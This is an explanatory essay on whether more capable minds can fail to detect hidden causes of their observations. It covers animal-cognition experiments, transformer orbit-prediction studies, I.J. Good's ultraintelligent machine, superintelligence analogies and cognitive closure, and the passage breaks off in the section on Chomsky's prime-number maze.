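# Can a more capable intelligence be unable to detect the processes behind its own observations?

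## What the question asks, and I.J. Good's remark of 1965

An observer can live with the effects of something for a lifetime and never find out that it exists. How far this holds, and whether greater intelligence protects against it, are questions for the study of animal minds, the philosophy of knowledge, the theory of computation and, since about 1960, writing on artificial intelligence. A mouse in a larder is the simplest case. It eats grain and cheese that came through farms, lorries and shops, and knows nothing about them. Mice have been in roughly this position for a long time. *Tracking the Near Eastern origins and European dispersal* (2020) dates the earliest house mice living alongside people, in settled villages of the Levant, to about 14,500 years ago, some two thousand years before anyone stored grain on a large scale.

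A *hidden process* produces an observer's observations but is not itself observed. For the mouse, it is the supply chain and the household that keeps the shelf full. The mouse *registers* this process, meaning that the process affects it, in this case by keeping it fed. The mouse may also *predict*, meaning that it forecasts its next observations better than chance, whether or not it knows what causes them.

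Laboratory mice predict meals fairly well. In *Food Anticipatory Activity Behavior of Mice*, Luby, Hsu and colleagues (2012) gave mice 60 per cent of their normal food in six small meals, one every four hours, from an automatic feeder, and filmed them. They counted a meal as anticipated when a mouse's activity rose by at least half beforehand and was well above the usual level for that part of the day. By day 32 the mice anticipated 3.6 of the six meals on average, against 0.69 for control mice that had food at all times. On day 42 the feeder dropped a plastic pellet instead of food at three of the mealtimes. The mice still grew active before these false meals, calmed down, and grew active again before the next meal was due. The pattern is even clearer with one meal a day. In *Midday meals do not impair mouse memory* (2018), every mouse became active one to three hours before its food came.

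Luby and colleagues take the persistence of the rhythm as evidence that the mice were not simply timing each meal from the one before. This suggests something more like an internal clock set by regular meals. A mouse could follow such a clock without any idea that there is a feeder, let alone that people programmed it.

To *detect* a hidden process is to have good grounds for believing that some such process is at work, without knowing which. A householder who finds a gnawed sack has detected something. If droppings then show that the culprit was a mouse and not a rat, the householder has also *identified* the process, which means telling which of the possible ones it is. Neither helps much with prediction, since the householder still can't say which sack will be next. The mice in the feeding experiments, by contrast, could predict, but nothing in their behaviour shows that they had grounds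 for believing in a cause. Any argument that people may be in the mouse's position depends on this gap between predicting and detecting, and experiments are needed to find out how large it is in animals.

To *understand* a process is to grasp how it works well enough to explain it and to say what would happen if it were changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Similarly, a person who knows about shops can predict that the larder shelf will be empty by the weekend if the shop shuts. The mouse learns this only when it finds the shelf empty. The encyclopedia also distinguishes identifying a cause from understanding it, using the example of someone who hears from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides.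 The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that this person now knows the cause, but would keep asking questions until they saw how it produces the tides.

### From Kepler to Newton, twice

The classic case of good prediction with little understanding comes from astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His model predicted the planets' positions with near-perfect precision but did not explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation explained why, and they also worked on problems unrelated to orbits.

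Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for the same step in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. They trained it on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems that were new to it. Then they trained it further on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at each point of its path. A system that had learned the law of gravity should have predicted the remaining forces correctly. The network predicted them badly, and when the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravitation that changed with the slice of data they used.

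That failure depended on fairly simple design choices. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of it to how the network represented positions. The earlier design divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random initial code, so the codes for neighbouring points were unrelated until training linked them. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from accumulating. Given a long history of positions, the network then fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they limited its input to the immediate past, it came to represent Newtonian forces.

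The result counts against treating a failure to understand as permanent. But people who already understood the process chose the change that moved the network from predicting towards something nearer understanding. They took the idea of the short view from Newton's mechanics, where over a small enough time step the next position depends only on the present one and the one before.

### More capable than whom?

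One mind is *more capable* than another if it is better across a wide range of intellectual tasks, even if it is worse at some of them. People are more capable than mice and may be less capable than something else. The British statistician I.J. Good had worked under Alan Turing at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. He thought of intelligence as a scale that engineers might climb, and nothing in this picture puts humans at the top. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he supposed that whoever could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could, at many times the expense, build one with that of a baby. A further small increase in cost would then reach "the baby Newton and better".

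A *cognitive gap* exists between two minds when one can understand a process that the other cannot. A difference in capability need not create such a gap. Many people have learned mechanics at school since Newton, though he was more capable than nearly all of them.

The question whether a more capable intelligence could fail to detect what lies behind its own observations can be read in two ways. The first is about a mind that faces a process run by a more capable mind, as the mouse does in the household and as people might with some future machine. Here the difference in ability between the two minds hides the process. A cleverer mouse would notice more, and one as clever as a person could in time work out how the larder is run.

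The question may also be about a process that no mind can find, however capable. Such a process need not come from anything more intelligent than the observer. It may have no mind behind it, or its maker may be much simpler than the observer, as when a short program produces digits that look random. Turing (1950) observed that most of the programs people could put into a computer would make it do something they could not make sense of, or would regard as completely random. He was speaking of human observers, and extending the claim to every possible mind would require much stronger results.

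Answering one question does not answer the other. Mice might never be able to understand what a lorry is, even if a sufficiently capable mind could find everything there is to find. Or people might be able to understand whatever more intelligent minds chose to do, while some processes remained undetectable to every mind. Both questions apply even to a mind far above the human level, since a still more capable mind may exist and some processes may be undetectable to any mind.

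### Good's sentence in its place

Good's 1965 remark, which bears on the question about more capable minds, comes from the introduction to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a monograph he drafted in April 1963 from talks given over the preceding months. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a stronger condition than "more capable", because the machine must surpass people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He had already sketched the idea in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM, where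 he put the price of the machine that would start the process at about $100 million.

The monograph is mostly about brains. Good argues that people need to know more about how human thought works to design the first ultraintelligent machine. He offers his own theory, which modifies the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of nerve cells acting together carry our concepts. He expects the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, and its behaviour to be "partly explicable" by this theory. He also expects it to learn from reward and punishment, rather as a child does, and suggests that tiny radio transmitters might connect its artificial neurons. But he writes that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

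By definition, Good's first machine already surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, yet he still expects people to explain some of its behaviour. So he does not treat superior capability as enough to put a machine beyond explanation. Its successors differ in that no human being will have designed them.

Good's remark about those successors is a modest claim about prediction. In 1963 he cannot guess the principles of machines that do not exist yet, and this would be true even if the machines were no more intelligent than he is. Stating the principle of an invention before anyone has made it is most of the work of inventing it. The engineers of 1800 could not have guessed the transistor, though plenty of people no more gifted than they were have since learned how it works. Good makes a milder version of the point in his 1962 essay. He says there is no need to work out how the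 machines would communicate with one another because they would suggest the method themselves, so our ignorance would last only until they did.

Good expects people to fear and respect the machines, and perhaps to love them. He does not say that people would fail to detect the machines or what they did. He says society will change "in an unimaginable way", which is a good reason to distrust any advance description of the change, but not a reason to think that the people living through it would fail to notice it.

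Good also does not say that the new principles would stay beyond understanding once someone explained them, and several of his remarks suggest that people could understand them. He says the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also wants the machine to be fluent in ordinary language, partly so that it can later teach its own instructor quickly. Later writers on AI safety went further and asked whether people would recognise a more capable agent's methods even when shown them.

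In his optimism about teaching, Good overlooks a difficulty. Someone could use instructions for controlling a machine without any idea why they worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute about whether telling people things can give them understanding. Myles Burnyeat held that it passes on knowledge, such as the time of the next train, but does not pass on understanding in the same way. Others reply that it can, so long as the listener already has the right concepts to build on. If they are right, a machine could explain its principles to people who had the concepts or could acquire them, but it is not obvious that people always could. An explanation might also be too long to learn. Good reckons that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. He uses the figure to compare human and machine memory, but it would also mean that nobody could learn an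 explanation that needed more statements than that.

### When a machine makes a judgement

Good came closer to the question of understanding in a note to the 1962 essay, repeating a point from an earlier paper. He suggested that we would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when it reached a decision whose logic its designers and programmers did not fully understand. He thought such decisions were likely in machines that learn by reinforcement, where success strengthens whatever inside the machine led to it.

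On this suggestion, calling a machine's decision a judgement describes how much onlookers know about it, not a special kind of event inside the machine. The same decision would presumably become a calculation again once somebody worked out its logic. The machine also doesn't have to be clever for its decisions to count as judgements. The programs Good had in view played draughts and proved elementary theorems, and were far less capable than their makers. A designer can lose track of a decision simply because long training, rather than the designer, determined how the machine would make it. In the 1959 lecture Good had allowed that engineers might even copy the structure of the brain without understanding it.

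In the same lecture, Good gives his own test for distinguishing understanding from "merely behaving right". For human beings, he thought the difference was mainly whether they could put the thing into words. He recalled one of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his old school, who was exceptionally intelligent but quite unable to describe the stroke. The car mechanic's test is stricter in that it requires knowing what will happen when a part fails, which a person who talks fluently about engines may not know, but it is looser in that the mechanic doesn't have to be able to explain it.

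Turing, whose paper is the first reference in the 1962 essay, anticipated Good's designers. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, but may still be able to predict its behavior to some extent. The teacher can then predict without understanding, as the mouse does with its meals. Good's position towards the machines that other machines will design is nearly the reverse, because he cannot predict their principles but, for all he says, might understand them perfectly well after a few lessons. The teacher knows that there is a machine and which machine it is, and Good at least knows what sort of thing is coming, but it is far from clear that the mouse knows anything similar about the larder.

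## The mouse analogy and what animals detect of human activity

Writers who suspect that people live among processes beyond their grasp often compare people to animals, though they choose different animals and don't all make the same point. The physicist David Wolpert wrote about his dog in a September 2022 essay for the magazine Aeon. In a passage reprinted by his employer, the Santa Fe Institute, he says the dog can sit on command and fetch a ball. But he suspects the dog cannot imagine that its food tin is "made from processed rocks", or that machines made from similar rocks make the white lines that lengthen across the sky. Wolpert asks whether the dog has any way of knowing that such ideas exist, and then asks the same about himself and the ideas he has never suspected.

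The blogger Tim Urban used a chimpanzee as his example in a January 2015 essay on artificial intelligence on the site Wait But Why. The chimpanzee can see a skyscraper, but he takes anything so huge to be part of nature, and it is "beyond him to realize that anyone can build a skyscraper" (quoted in Toph's Notes). Urban arranges minds on a staircase and argues that a machine two steps above people would do things they could never comprehend, "even if the machine tried to explain it to us" (quoted in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, 2016).

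The chimpanzee neither understands the building nor detects that it had builders. When Urban applies the comparison to people, he keeps only the failure to understand. Someone who can't follow a machine's explanation still knows that the machine exists and has done something. Urban was more cautious in a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, where he said only that people "might not even be able to understand" what such a machine did.

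The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares man and mouse in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to discuss the growth of machine intelligence and the power it would bring, not what a mouse notices. According to a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom adopts the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that Einstein and the village idiot are very close in intelligence compared with man and mouse. He concludes that a machine would take much longer to get from mouse to man than from an average man to Einstein. He also expects a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field, to be to people what people are to mice.

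Other writers have used rats, gorillas and ants in arguments about concepts, hidden civilisations and the methods of cleverer agents. Of the versions above, only Wolpert's dog example raises the question of what people can detect as well as what the animal can.

### The argument in five steps

The mouse in the larder can stand for the whole family of analogies. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

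1. Animals register the effects of human processes.
2. They can neither understand these processes nor detect that there is anything to understand.
3. An animal cannot see from the inside that it lacks this ability.
4. People have abilities that animals lack, but nothing shows that they have the last ability that matters.
5. So people, or any other mind, may be in the same position.

The word "may" in the last step could mean only that nobody can rule out that people are in the mouse's position, or it could make the stronger claim that they are in it, and that processes they cannot discover shape what they observe. The first four steps support only the weaker claim, because being unable to rule something out is not a reason to believe it.

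If the third step holds for every mind, so does the weak conclusion, however capable the mind. This makes the conclusion less informative than it sounds. It would be true even of a mind that could find everything, since that mind could not prove that it could.

The argument also depends on someone knowing more than the animal does. Wolpert can say that his dog cannot conceive of smelting because he knows about smelting himself. Nobody can give a similar example for people, because giving it would require conceiving of the process. The evidence has to come from animals, and from any reasons to think that people are limited in the same way.

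### Pigeons on a timer

Few people would claim that animals understand human industry. Scientific American's *Yes, We Can Communicate with Animals* states that no dog or ape will ever learn a word or gesture for "bacteria", "economy" or "atom", because the concepts are beyond them. The claim that animals cannot detect anything behind their observations is more doubtful, and psychologists have come close to testing it.

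B.F. Skinner's pigeons were in a very simple version of the mouse's position. *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948) describes how he put hungry birds in a cage for a few minutes a day, where a food hopper swung into reach at regular intervals regardless of what the bird did. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree on how often they occurred. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals. Another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two more swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

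Skinner thought that food strengthens whatever a bird happens to be doing when the food arrives. The bird then repeats that behavior more often, which makes it more likely to coincide with the next meal. He thought the pigeons behaved as if their movements produced the food, and compared them to a bowler who keeps twisting an arm after releasing the ball. On this account, the pigeons were worse off than a mouse with no idea where its food came from, because they acted on the wrong cause.

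John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971) and recorded more closely what the birds did between meals. Early in each interval the birds turned or moved about the cage. As the next meal approached, they mostly pecked near the feeder, whether or not the food depended on a peck. In the first sessions the birds often had their heads in the feeder opening when the food came. Pecking replaced that posture, although on Skinner's account the posture should have become the habit.

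Pigeons peck at food, so pecking just before a meal looks like anticipation, much like the restlessness of laboratory mice before their feeder opens. A bird can peck because food is due without having any belief about what brings it. The later experiment therefore removes Skinner's evidence that pigeons believe in a false cause, but it provides no evidence that they detect the true one.

The feeder ran on a timer regardless of what the birds did, so a pigeon that had worked this out would have had no reason to behave differently. A person in the cage would probably suspect a timer within minutes, but mainly because people grow up with timers.

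### Rats and the missing light

To test whether an animal reasons about an unseen cause, researchers need a situation in which such reasoning would lead to different behaviour than habit would. For example, someone who sees a barometer's needle fall expects rain, but someone who pushes the needle down does not, because they know that their push, rather than a drop in air pressure, moved it.

Aaron Blaisdell and his colleagues built something like a barometer for rats. *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006) describes six days of training for each rat. In four trials a day, a light came on and a tone followed. In four others, the same light came on and sugar water followed. The tone and the sugar water never came together. Some rats heard clicks instead of seeing the light, and for some the tone swapped roles with a noise. A rat that had learned that the light caused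 both the tone and the sugar water could infer from the tone that the light must have come on and that the feeder might contain sugar water.

The researchers then put a lever in the cage. When one rat pressed its lever, it heard the tone, and so did a rat in the next cage that had done nothing to cause it. The rat at the lever knew where the tone had come from, so it had no reason to infer a light or to expect sugar water. Causal Bayes nets, a mathematical way of representing causes and their effects, express the difference like this:

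P(sugar water | tone) > P(sugar water | do(tone))

The left side is the probability of sugar water given that the tone has sounded in the ordinary way. On the right, "do(tone)" means that someone has made the tone sound. If rats only formed associations between events, the two sides should be equal, because the tone would make the rats think of food whatever had caused it, as Leising, Wong and colleagues explain in *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats*.

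Rats that had produced the tone themselves poked their noses into the feeder less than those that had merely heard it. As a check, the researchers used a second sound that had accompanied the sugar water directly during training. Whether a rat had produced this sound made no significant difference. The evidence is fairly thin, though. The team analysed only 23 of its 32 rats, after losing four to equipment failures and excluding five that had not learned to expect food after the light. The test of whether the rats treated the two sounds differently had a p-value of 0.05, right at the usual threshold for significance.

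The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that a rat pressing the lever can't have its nose in the feeder at the same moment. Against this, they pointed out that rats producing the second sound had no trouble both pressing and poking. Rats in the two tone conditions also pressed about equally often, 21 times on average when the lever sounded the tone and 19 when it did nothing.

In another experiment, with forty rats, the researchers compared this arrangement with a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light came before the sugar water. In a chain, making the tone should not reduce a rat's expectation of food. But while the tone was sounding, rats that had made it poked less than rats that had only heard it, and this reduction did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. The predicted difference appeared later, ten to twenty seconds after the tone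 ended, when making the tone reduced poking in the original arrangement but not in the chain. A programming error had lost the record of lever presses, so the researchers could not repeat their check on how busy the rats had been.

The causal interpretation also needs several assumptions. *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* (2018) lists some of them. The rats must treat earlier events as causes of later ones, combine links they learned separately into a single model, and quickly come to see the tone as an effect of the lever.

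Other experiments suggest that rats can take account of what they cannot see. Researchers covered a light bulb with a metal shield, and according to *The conjunction fallacy in rats* (2023), rats understand that the shield could be hiding a light. In some conditions they behave as if the light is on behind it. If so, a rat can distinguish the absence of a light from a blocked view of one, and the third step of the argument is not true of everything an animal fails to detect. But knowing that something blocks the view is very different from knowing that one lacks a concept.

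### The stick and the hidden person

A more direct test is to have a person act out of the animal's sight. *New Caledonian crows reason about hidden causal agents* (Taylor, Miller and Gray, 2012) describes such a test with eight crows of this tool-making species. The crows wanted food from a box near a screened hide, and a stick could poke out of the hide towards them. In one set of trials, two people entered the aviary, one went into the hide, the stick moved, and both people left. In the other set, only one person entered the aviary, and the stick moved although nobody had gone into the hide.

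A crow that attributed the stick's movement to the person in the hide could relax once it had seen that person leave. When the stick had moved with nobody in the hide, the crows had no such reassurance, and they inspected the hide more often and gave up on the food more often. *Study shows crows able to infer actions of hidden agent* (2012) gives a similar account, in which the crows kept away from the box until they had seen the person come out and walk off.

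Three psychologists, Dymond, Haselgrove and McGregor (2013), objected in *Clever crows or unbalanced birds?* that the trials with the hidden person always came first. The crows might have grown warier simply because they had seen the stick more often, an effect called sensitisation, or they might have learned to associate the hide with an unpleasant stick, whoever was in it. The two sets of trials also differed in other ways, including the number of people and the way the stick moved. The three psychologists called the findings "uninterpretable" until someone repeated the experiment with the order varied.

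Taylor's team had already expected repetition to calm the crows, an effect called habituation, and so to reduce inspections in the later trials. But the crows inspected the hide more in those trials. In their reply, *Clear evidence of habituation counters counterbalancing* (2013), the team maintained that habituation had taken place. In the science writer Kelly Servick's report *Clever crows may grasp hidden causes* (2012), Taylor had also said that the birds could not simply have linked the stick or the person with danger, because they judged the risk differently in the two situations.

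Habituation would address the concern about sensitisation, but not the other differences between the trials. Varying the order with a new group of birds would have been better than arguing about whether repetition should strengthen or weaken the birds' response. According to the 2020 review *The Role of Animal Cognition in Human-Wildlife Interactions*, the evidence that animals recognise humans as causes was still controversial.

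Later experiments with the same species had mixed results. In *New Caledonian crows infer the weight of objects from observing their movements* (2019), crows judged whether objects were light or heavy by how they moved in a breeze, without picking them up. But National Geographic's *Intelligent crows flunk causality test but babies pass* describes a 2014 study in which crows failed to use what they had learned about a cause to produce a new action themselves. Taylor, who also worked on that study, speculated that the ability to learn about causes by observation alone was one reason for human success.

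### Familiar causes and new kinds of cause

Even on the most generous reading of these experiments, each hidden cause was of a kind the animal already knew, so none of the animals had to suppose there was a kind of thing it had never encountered. The rats had seen the light come on dozens of times before they had to infer it. The crows knew what people were and had watched one walk into the hide.

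The second step of the argument is therefore too strong. A mouse may well detect the last link in the supply chain, since it can hear and smell the person who fills the shelf. It might even infer that the person is in the kitchen when it cannot see them. But no mouse in a town house has met anything like the lorry or the farm, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a mouse could conceive of them.

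This supports the claim the argument needs, that a mind can register a process, detect the part nearest to it, and miss nearly all the rest. But although nobody has seen an animal infer an unfamiliar kind of cause, the experiments don't show that no animal could. A test would be difficult to design, because an animal that had formed such an idea would have to act on it in a way that differed from habit.

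The argument takes for granted that a chimpanzee can't recognize a skyscraper as something built, which Urban presents as obvious. He may be right, but seeing a building as someone's work means attributing an effect to an agent, as the crows perhaps did with the stick. Whether a chimpanzee that watched a building site for a year would still take the finished tower for part of nature is an empirical question.

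### Do people have the last ability that matters?

The fourth step compares people to mice, and the obvious reply is that people differ in the relevant respect because they have language, science, and the general idea of a cause that nobody has identified yet.

Astronomers discovered Neptune by inferring a hidden cause of a familiar kind, as the rats did, though from much subtler evidence. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that place.

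Le Verrier then noticed that Mercury's orbit was also turning slightly faster than it should. He again proposed an unseen planet, but this time there was none. Nobody thought of the actual cause until 1915, when Albert Einstein explained the motion with a theory in which mass curves space and time. For more than fifty years, astronomers could detect the effect of this process on Mercury's orbit but lacked the concepts to explain it.

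So people can sometimes detect a process they have no concept for. Here, a small mismatch between a precise prediction and an observation revealed the process. A process that produces no mismatch can't be detected this way. If the larder is always full, a mouse would take that to be how the world is, and people could in principle mistake some steady effect for a law of nature in the same way.

Wolpert, in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the longer paper behind the Aeon essay, gives several reasons for thinking that people lack abilities they would need. One is statistical. Billions of species have existed, and all except ours were unable to grasp the whole of physical reality, since none could understand all of human science. Wolpert applies a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has turned out the same way in all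 of n cases, the probability that it will do so in the next case is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion.

Wolpert admits that this calculation is crude, and it has a serious problem. The same calculation would show that human beings almost certainly have no science. No other species has developed one, so the rule gives odds of about a billion to one that we haven't either. The rule works when we know of nothing that sets the next case apart from the others. But Wolpert picks out the other species by their inability to follow human science, which already sets human beings apart.

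He also argues from evolution. Brains use a great deal of energy, so natural selection should leave a species with little more intelligence than it needs. Wolpert supposes that a complete science requires some abilities that were of no use to early humans and did not arise as side effects of useful ones. If so, people will not have them. The conclusion follows, but it depends on that supposition. Early humans had no use for particle physics either, yet their descendants developed it with abilities that must have evolved for other reasons. It is still an open question how far such side effects extend.

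Wolpert's answer to the point about language and science is more persuasive. Writing, mathematics and computers have greatly enlarged the abilities people started with, and each improvement helps to produce the next. But he doubts that they have added any wholly new kind of ability, and suggests that they might never do so, just as a species' evolutionary past limits the forms it can take later. Nobody has shown that he is wrong, but there is no good way to count kinds of ability, so it is hard to say what would qualify as a new one. He separately argues that the form of human language limits human mathematics, but that claim is more about concepts than about animals.

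Together, these arguments make the weak conclusion more reasonable but don't establish the strong one. They also concern whether a species can grasp the whole of physical reality, which is a demanding standard. A species could fall short of it and still be able to detect nearly everything that affects that species.

### Nobody understands the supply chain

People understand less of their own supply chain than the analogy suggests. In an essay for the website Edge, the musician Brian Eno lists what he does not understand about an ordinary morning at a country cottage. He does not know how his heating oil was refined or how it reached the house, where his porridge came from, how a supermarket chain works, or what happens when he sends an email. He thinks that nobody understands more than a tiny part of the civilisation that provides these things, and that people get along by trusting it.

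Both people and the mouse would fail a test of whether one individual could explain the whole process. But Eno had to know that oilfields, refineries and commercial transactions were involved to list them as things he was ignorant about, so he had detected the supply chain and identified many of its parts. He could also find out about any part by asking an engineer or visiting a refinery, and somebody understands each part well enough to run it. A mouse can't learn about lorries from other mice, because no mouse knows about them.

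Much of what a person knows about hidden causes comes from other people, so the gap between people and animals may not be due to intelligence alone. In *Superintelligence 8*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant asks why human success should be credited to general intelligence when better ways of storing and passing on information might explain it. A person who had grown up alone in the larder, without language, might be little better than the mouse at guessing that farms exist.

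If culture accounts for a large part of the difference, comparing one human brain with one mouse brain is misleading, and a limit on what one person can work out need not limit what people can find out together over several centuries. For the argument from analogy to work, human inquiry as a whole would have to be in the mouse's position, which is much harder to support with a story about one dog.

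### No single ladder

With his staircase, Urban assumes that minds can be ranked from lower to higher, and that a step up from people would be like the step from chimpanzees to people. Kevin Kelly (2017), a founding editor of Wired, rejects this picture in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each of which can be stronger or weaker. A squirrel, he says, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He also says there is no scientific basis for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. *The Black Box Fallacy*, on the Foresight Institute's website, compares the line from cockroaches through people to superintelligence with the medieval Great Chain of Being, which put beasts below men and men below angels and God.

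The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel strengthen the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so any single score would depend on arbitrary choices. An equally sensible scoring system could give a very different ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to be "strange" intelligences, with superhuman abilities in some areas and surprising weaknesses in others.

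This weakens Urban's argument, which needs the gap between people and the machine to resemble the gap between chimpanzees and people. It does less damage to the five-step argument, which needs only a mind that lacks some ability. If there are many separate abilities, a mind could lack any one of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves suggest that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people will fail to appreciate what it is doing.

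The objection also undermines the reassuring idea, which the ladder seems to imply, that a higher mind can detect whatever a lower one can. If abilities do not all increase together, a mind that is more capable overall may miss something that a simpler one picks up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that some fish can sense electric fields in water that people cannot. They also discuss pictures that look ordinary to people but that image-recognition programs consistently misidentify. Researchers led by Andrew Ilyas showed in 2019 that the programs were responding to regular patterns in the images that people could not see.

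Those programs were far less capable than the people who built them, yet they used information that people had always had but never noticed. People needed experiments to discover it, just as they needed instruments to discover electric fields, because ordinary perception had revealed neither. Kelly similarly says that physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would learn nothing new about particles without data from a collider.

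### The elephant and the mouse

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to people what people are to mice. Davis accepts that the difference between man and mouse is enormous, but asks, "What if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse, but nothing like the power that humans have over mice. Davis adds that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the final increase that produced them, but that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power.

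He also doubts that speed can add much. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one does, given ten times as long. In the mouse analogy, then, a difference in speed alone does not create a cognitive gap, because a slower mind with enough time and good records could follow everything the faster one had done.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI points out that the gap between an elephant and a mouse tells us little about machines, which could differ from brains in ways that no two mammals do. A machine that thought a million times as fast as a person could do about 2,700 years of intellectual work in a day. People might be able to follow all of it in principle, but they would not live long enough. MIRI also says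 that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity only to keep his illustrations simple, and that his argument works just as well if intelligence is a set of separate abilities.

The reply is right that animals are a poor guide to how large the gap could be. But the dispute is about power, and power tends to leave evidence. Wolpert relies on this to argue that no other species has a science as good as ours that people are too limited to notice. A species with such knowledge and the means to use it, he thinks, would have transformed the planet, as people have. He says the human transformation is obvious even to other animals.

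Animals certainly feel the effects of human activity, often by losing their habitat. It is less clear whether they detect the activity itself, since an animal could experience a ploughed field or a dammed river as just another change in the landscape. Wolpert's test works only for an observer who can tell what somebody has made from what would have been there anyway. Urban's chimpanzee fails to make this distinction when he looks at the skyscraper.

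## Whether some concepts are out of reach for a kind of mind

If Urban is right about the chimpanzee, it sees the skyscraper and lacks only the idea that somebody could build one, so looking harder would not help. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), named this kind of limit *cognitive closure*. A type of mind M is closed to a property P exactly when "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P", and to a theory T exactly when they cannot extend to an understanding of T.

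The definition is about types of mind, so a student who never learns calculus is not an example, because other people with the same type of mind do learn it. Closure is also relative to a particular property or theory. McGinn says that what is closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and what is closed to a monkey may be open to people. His example of something closed to monkeys is the property of being an electron, which is real even though monkeys can't conceive of it. The concept-forming procedures are the ways a mind gets new concepts, such as perceiving things, examining its own experience, or working from concepts it already has.

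Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, do not count ignorance as closure if it comes from a lack of time, money or interest. They also require the obstacle to lie in the mind and not in the world. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe is not closure, because any creature in our position would have the same trouble. Nor is our inability to predict an event that has no determining cause, since even a godlike mind could not predict it. Closure therefore concerns gaps between minds, not processes that would stay hidden from every mind.

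A mind that is closed to an explanation can still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, so it could never form the concept of an atom. It might still have "an inkling of what needs to be explained", and if it were fairly intelligent and curious, the physical world would puzzle it permanently.

McGinn is sure that some natural property of the brain produces conscious experience, but he argues that people can never form a concept of that property. If he is right, people have detected the process and know that it happens in the brain, but they will never understand it.

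### Does every mind have limits?

According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), Jerry Fodor made a broader claim in 1983: any finite cognitive system has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". The argument does not depend on how minds evolved, so if it works for people, it also works for a superintelligence.

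But a structure need not exclude anything that matters. The 26 letters of the alphabet, for example, are enough to spell every English word. Fodor also needs a reason to think that the structure excludes something.

Mathematics provides an example of concepts that are out of a mind's reach. Suppose a mind can have only thoughts that it could write in some language as finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. All such strings can go into one numbered list, with the shortest first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no numbered list can contain every real number. So almost all real numbers have no description in that mind's language, however capable the mind is. Fodor's conclusion that some concepts are out of reach therefore holds for minds of this sort, but it may not matter much in this case. Nobody knows of a process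 that depends on one of these numbers, although nobody could name the number if such a process existed.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) adds that a mystery is always a mystery for some organism, and that what is a mystery for people may come by instinct to ants and bees. He considers it a truism that such limits exist. The genes that enable people to grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects that whatever gives a mind its scope likewise sets its limits.

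McGinn himself doubts this argument. In a later essay, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he asks why being good at knowing some things should make a creature bad at knowing others, and points out that some animals have eyes in the back of their heads. Chomsky's comparison works for limbs because one limb can't easily be both an arm and a wing. Concepts don't obviously exclude one another in this way, since physicists didn't have to give up any older concepts to make room for the atom.

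### The rat in the prime number maze

Chomsky's standard example of a mystery is a maze in which a rat must turn right at every prime number. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he says that people can train rats to run quite complicated mazes but never this one, because rats lack the concept of a prime number and nobody can give it to them.

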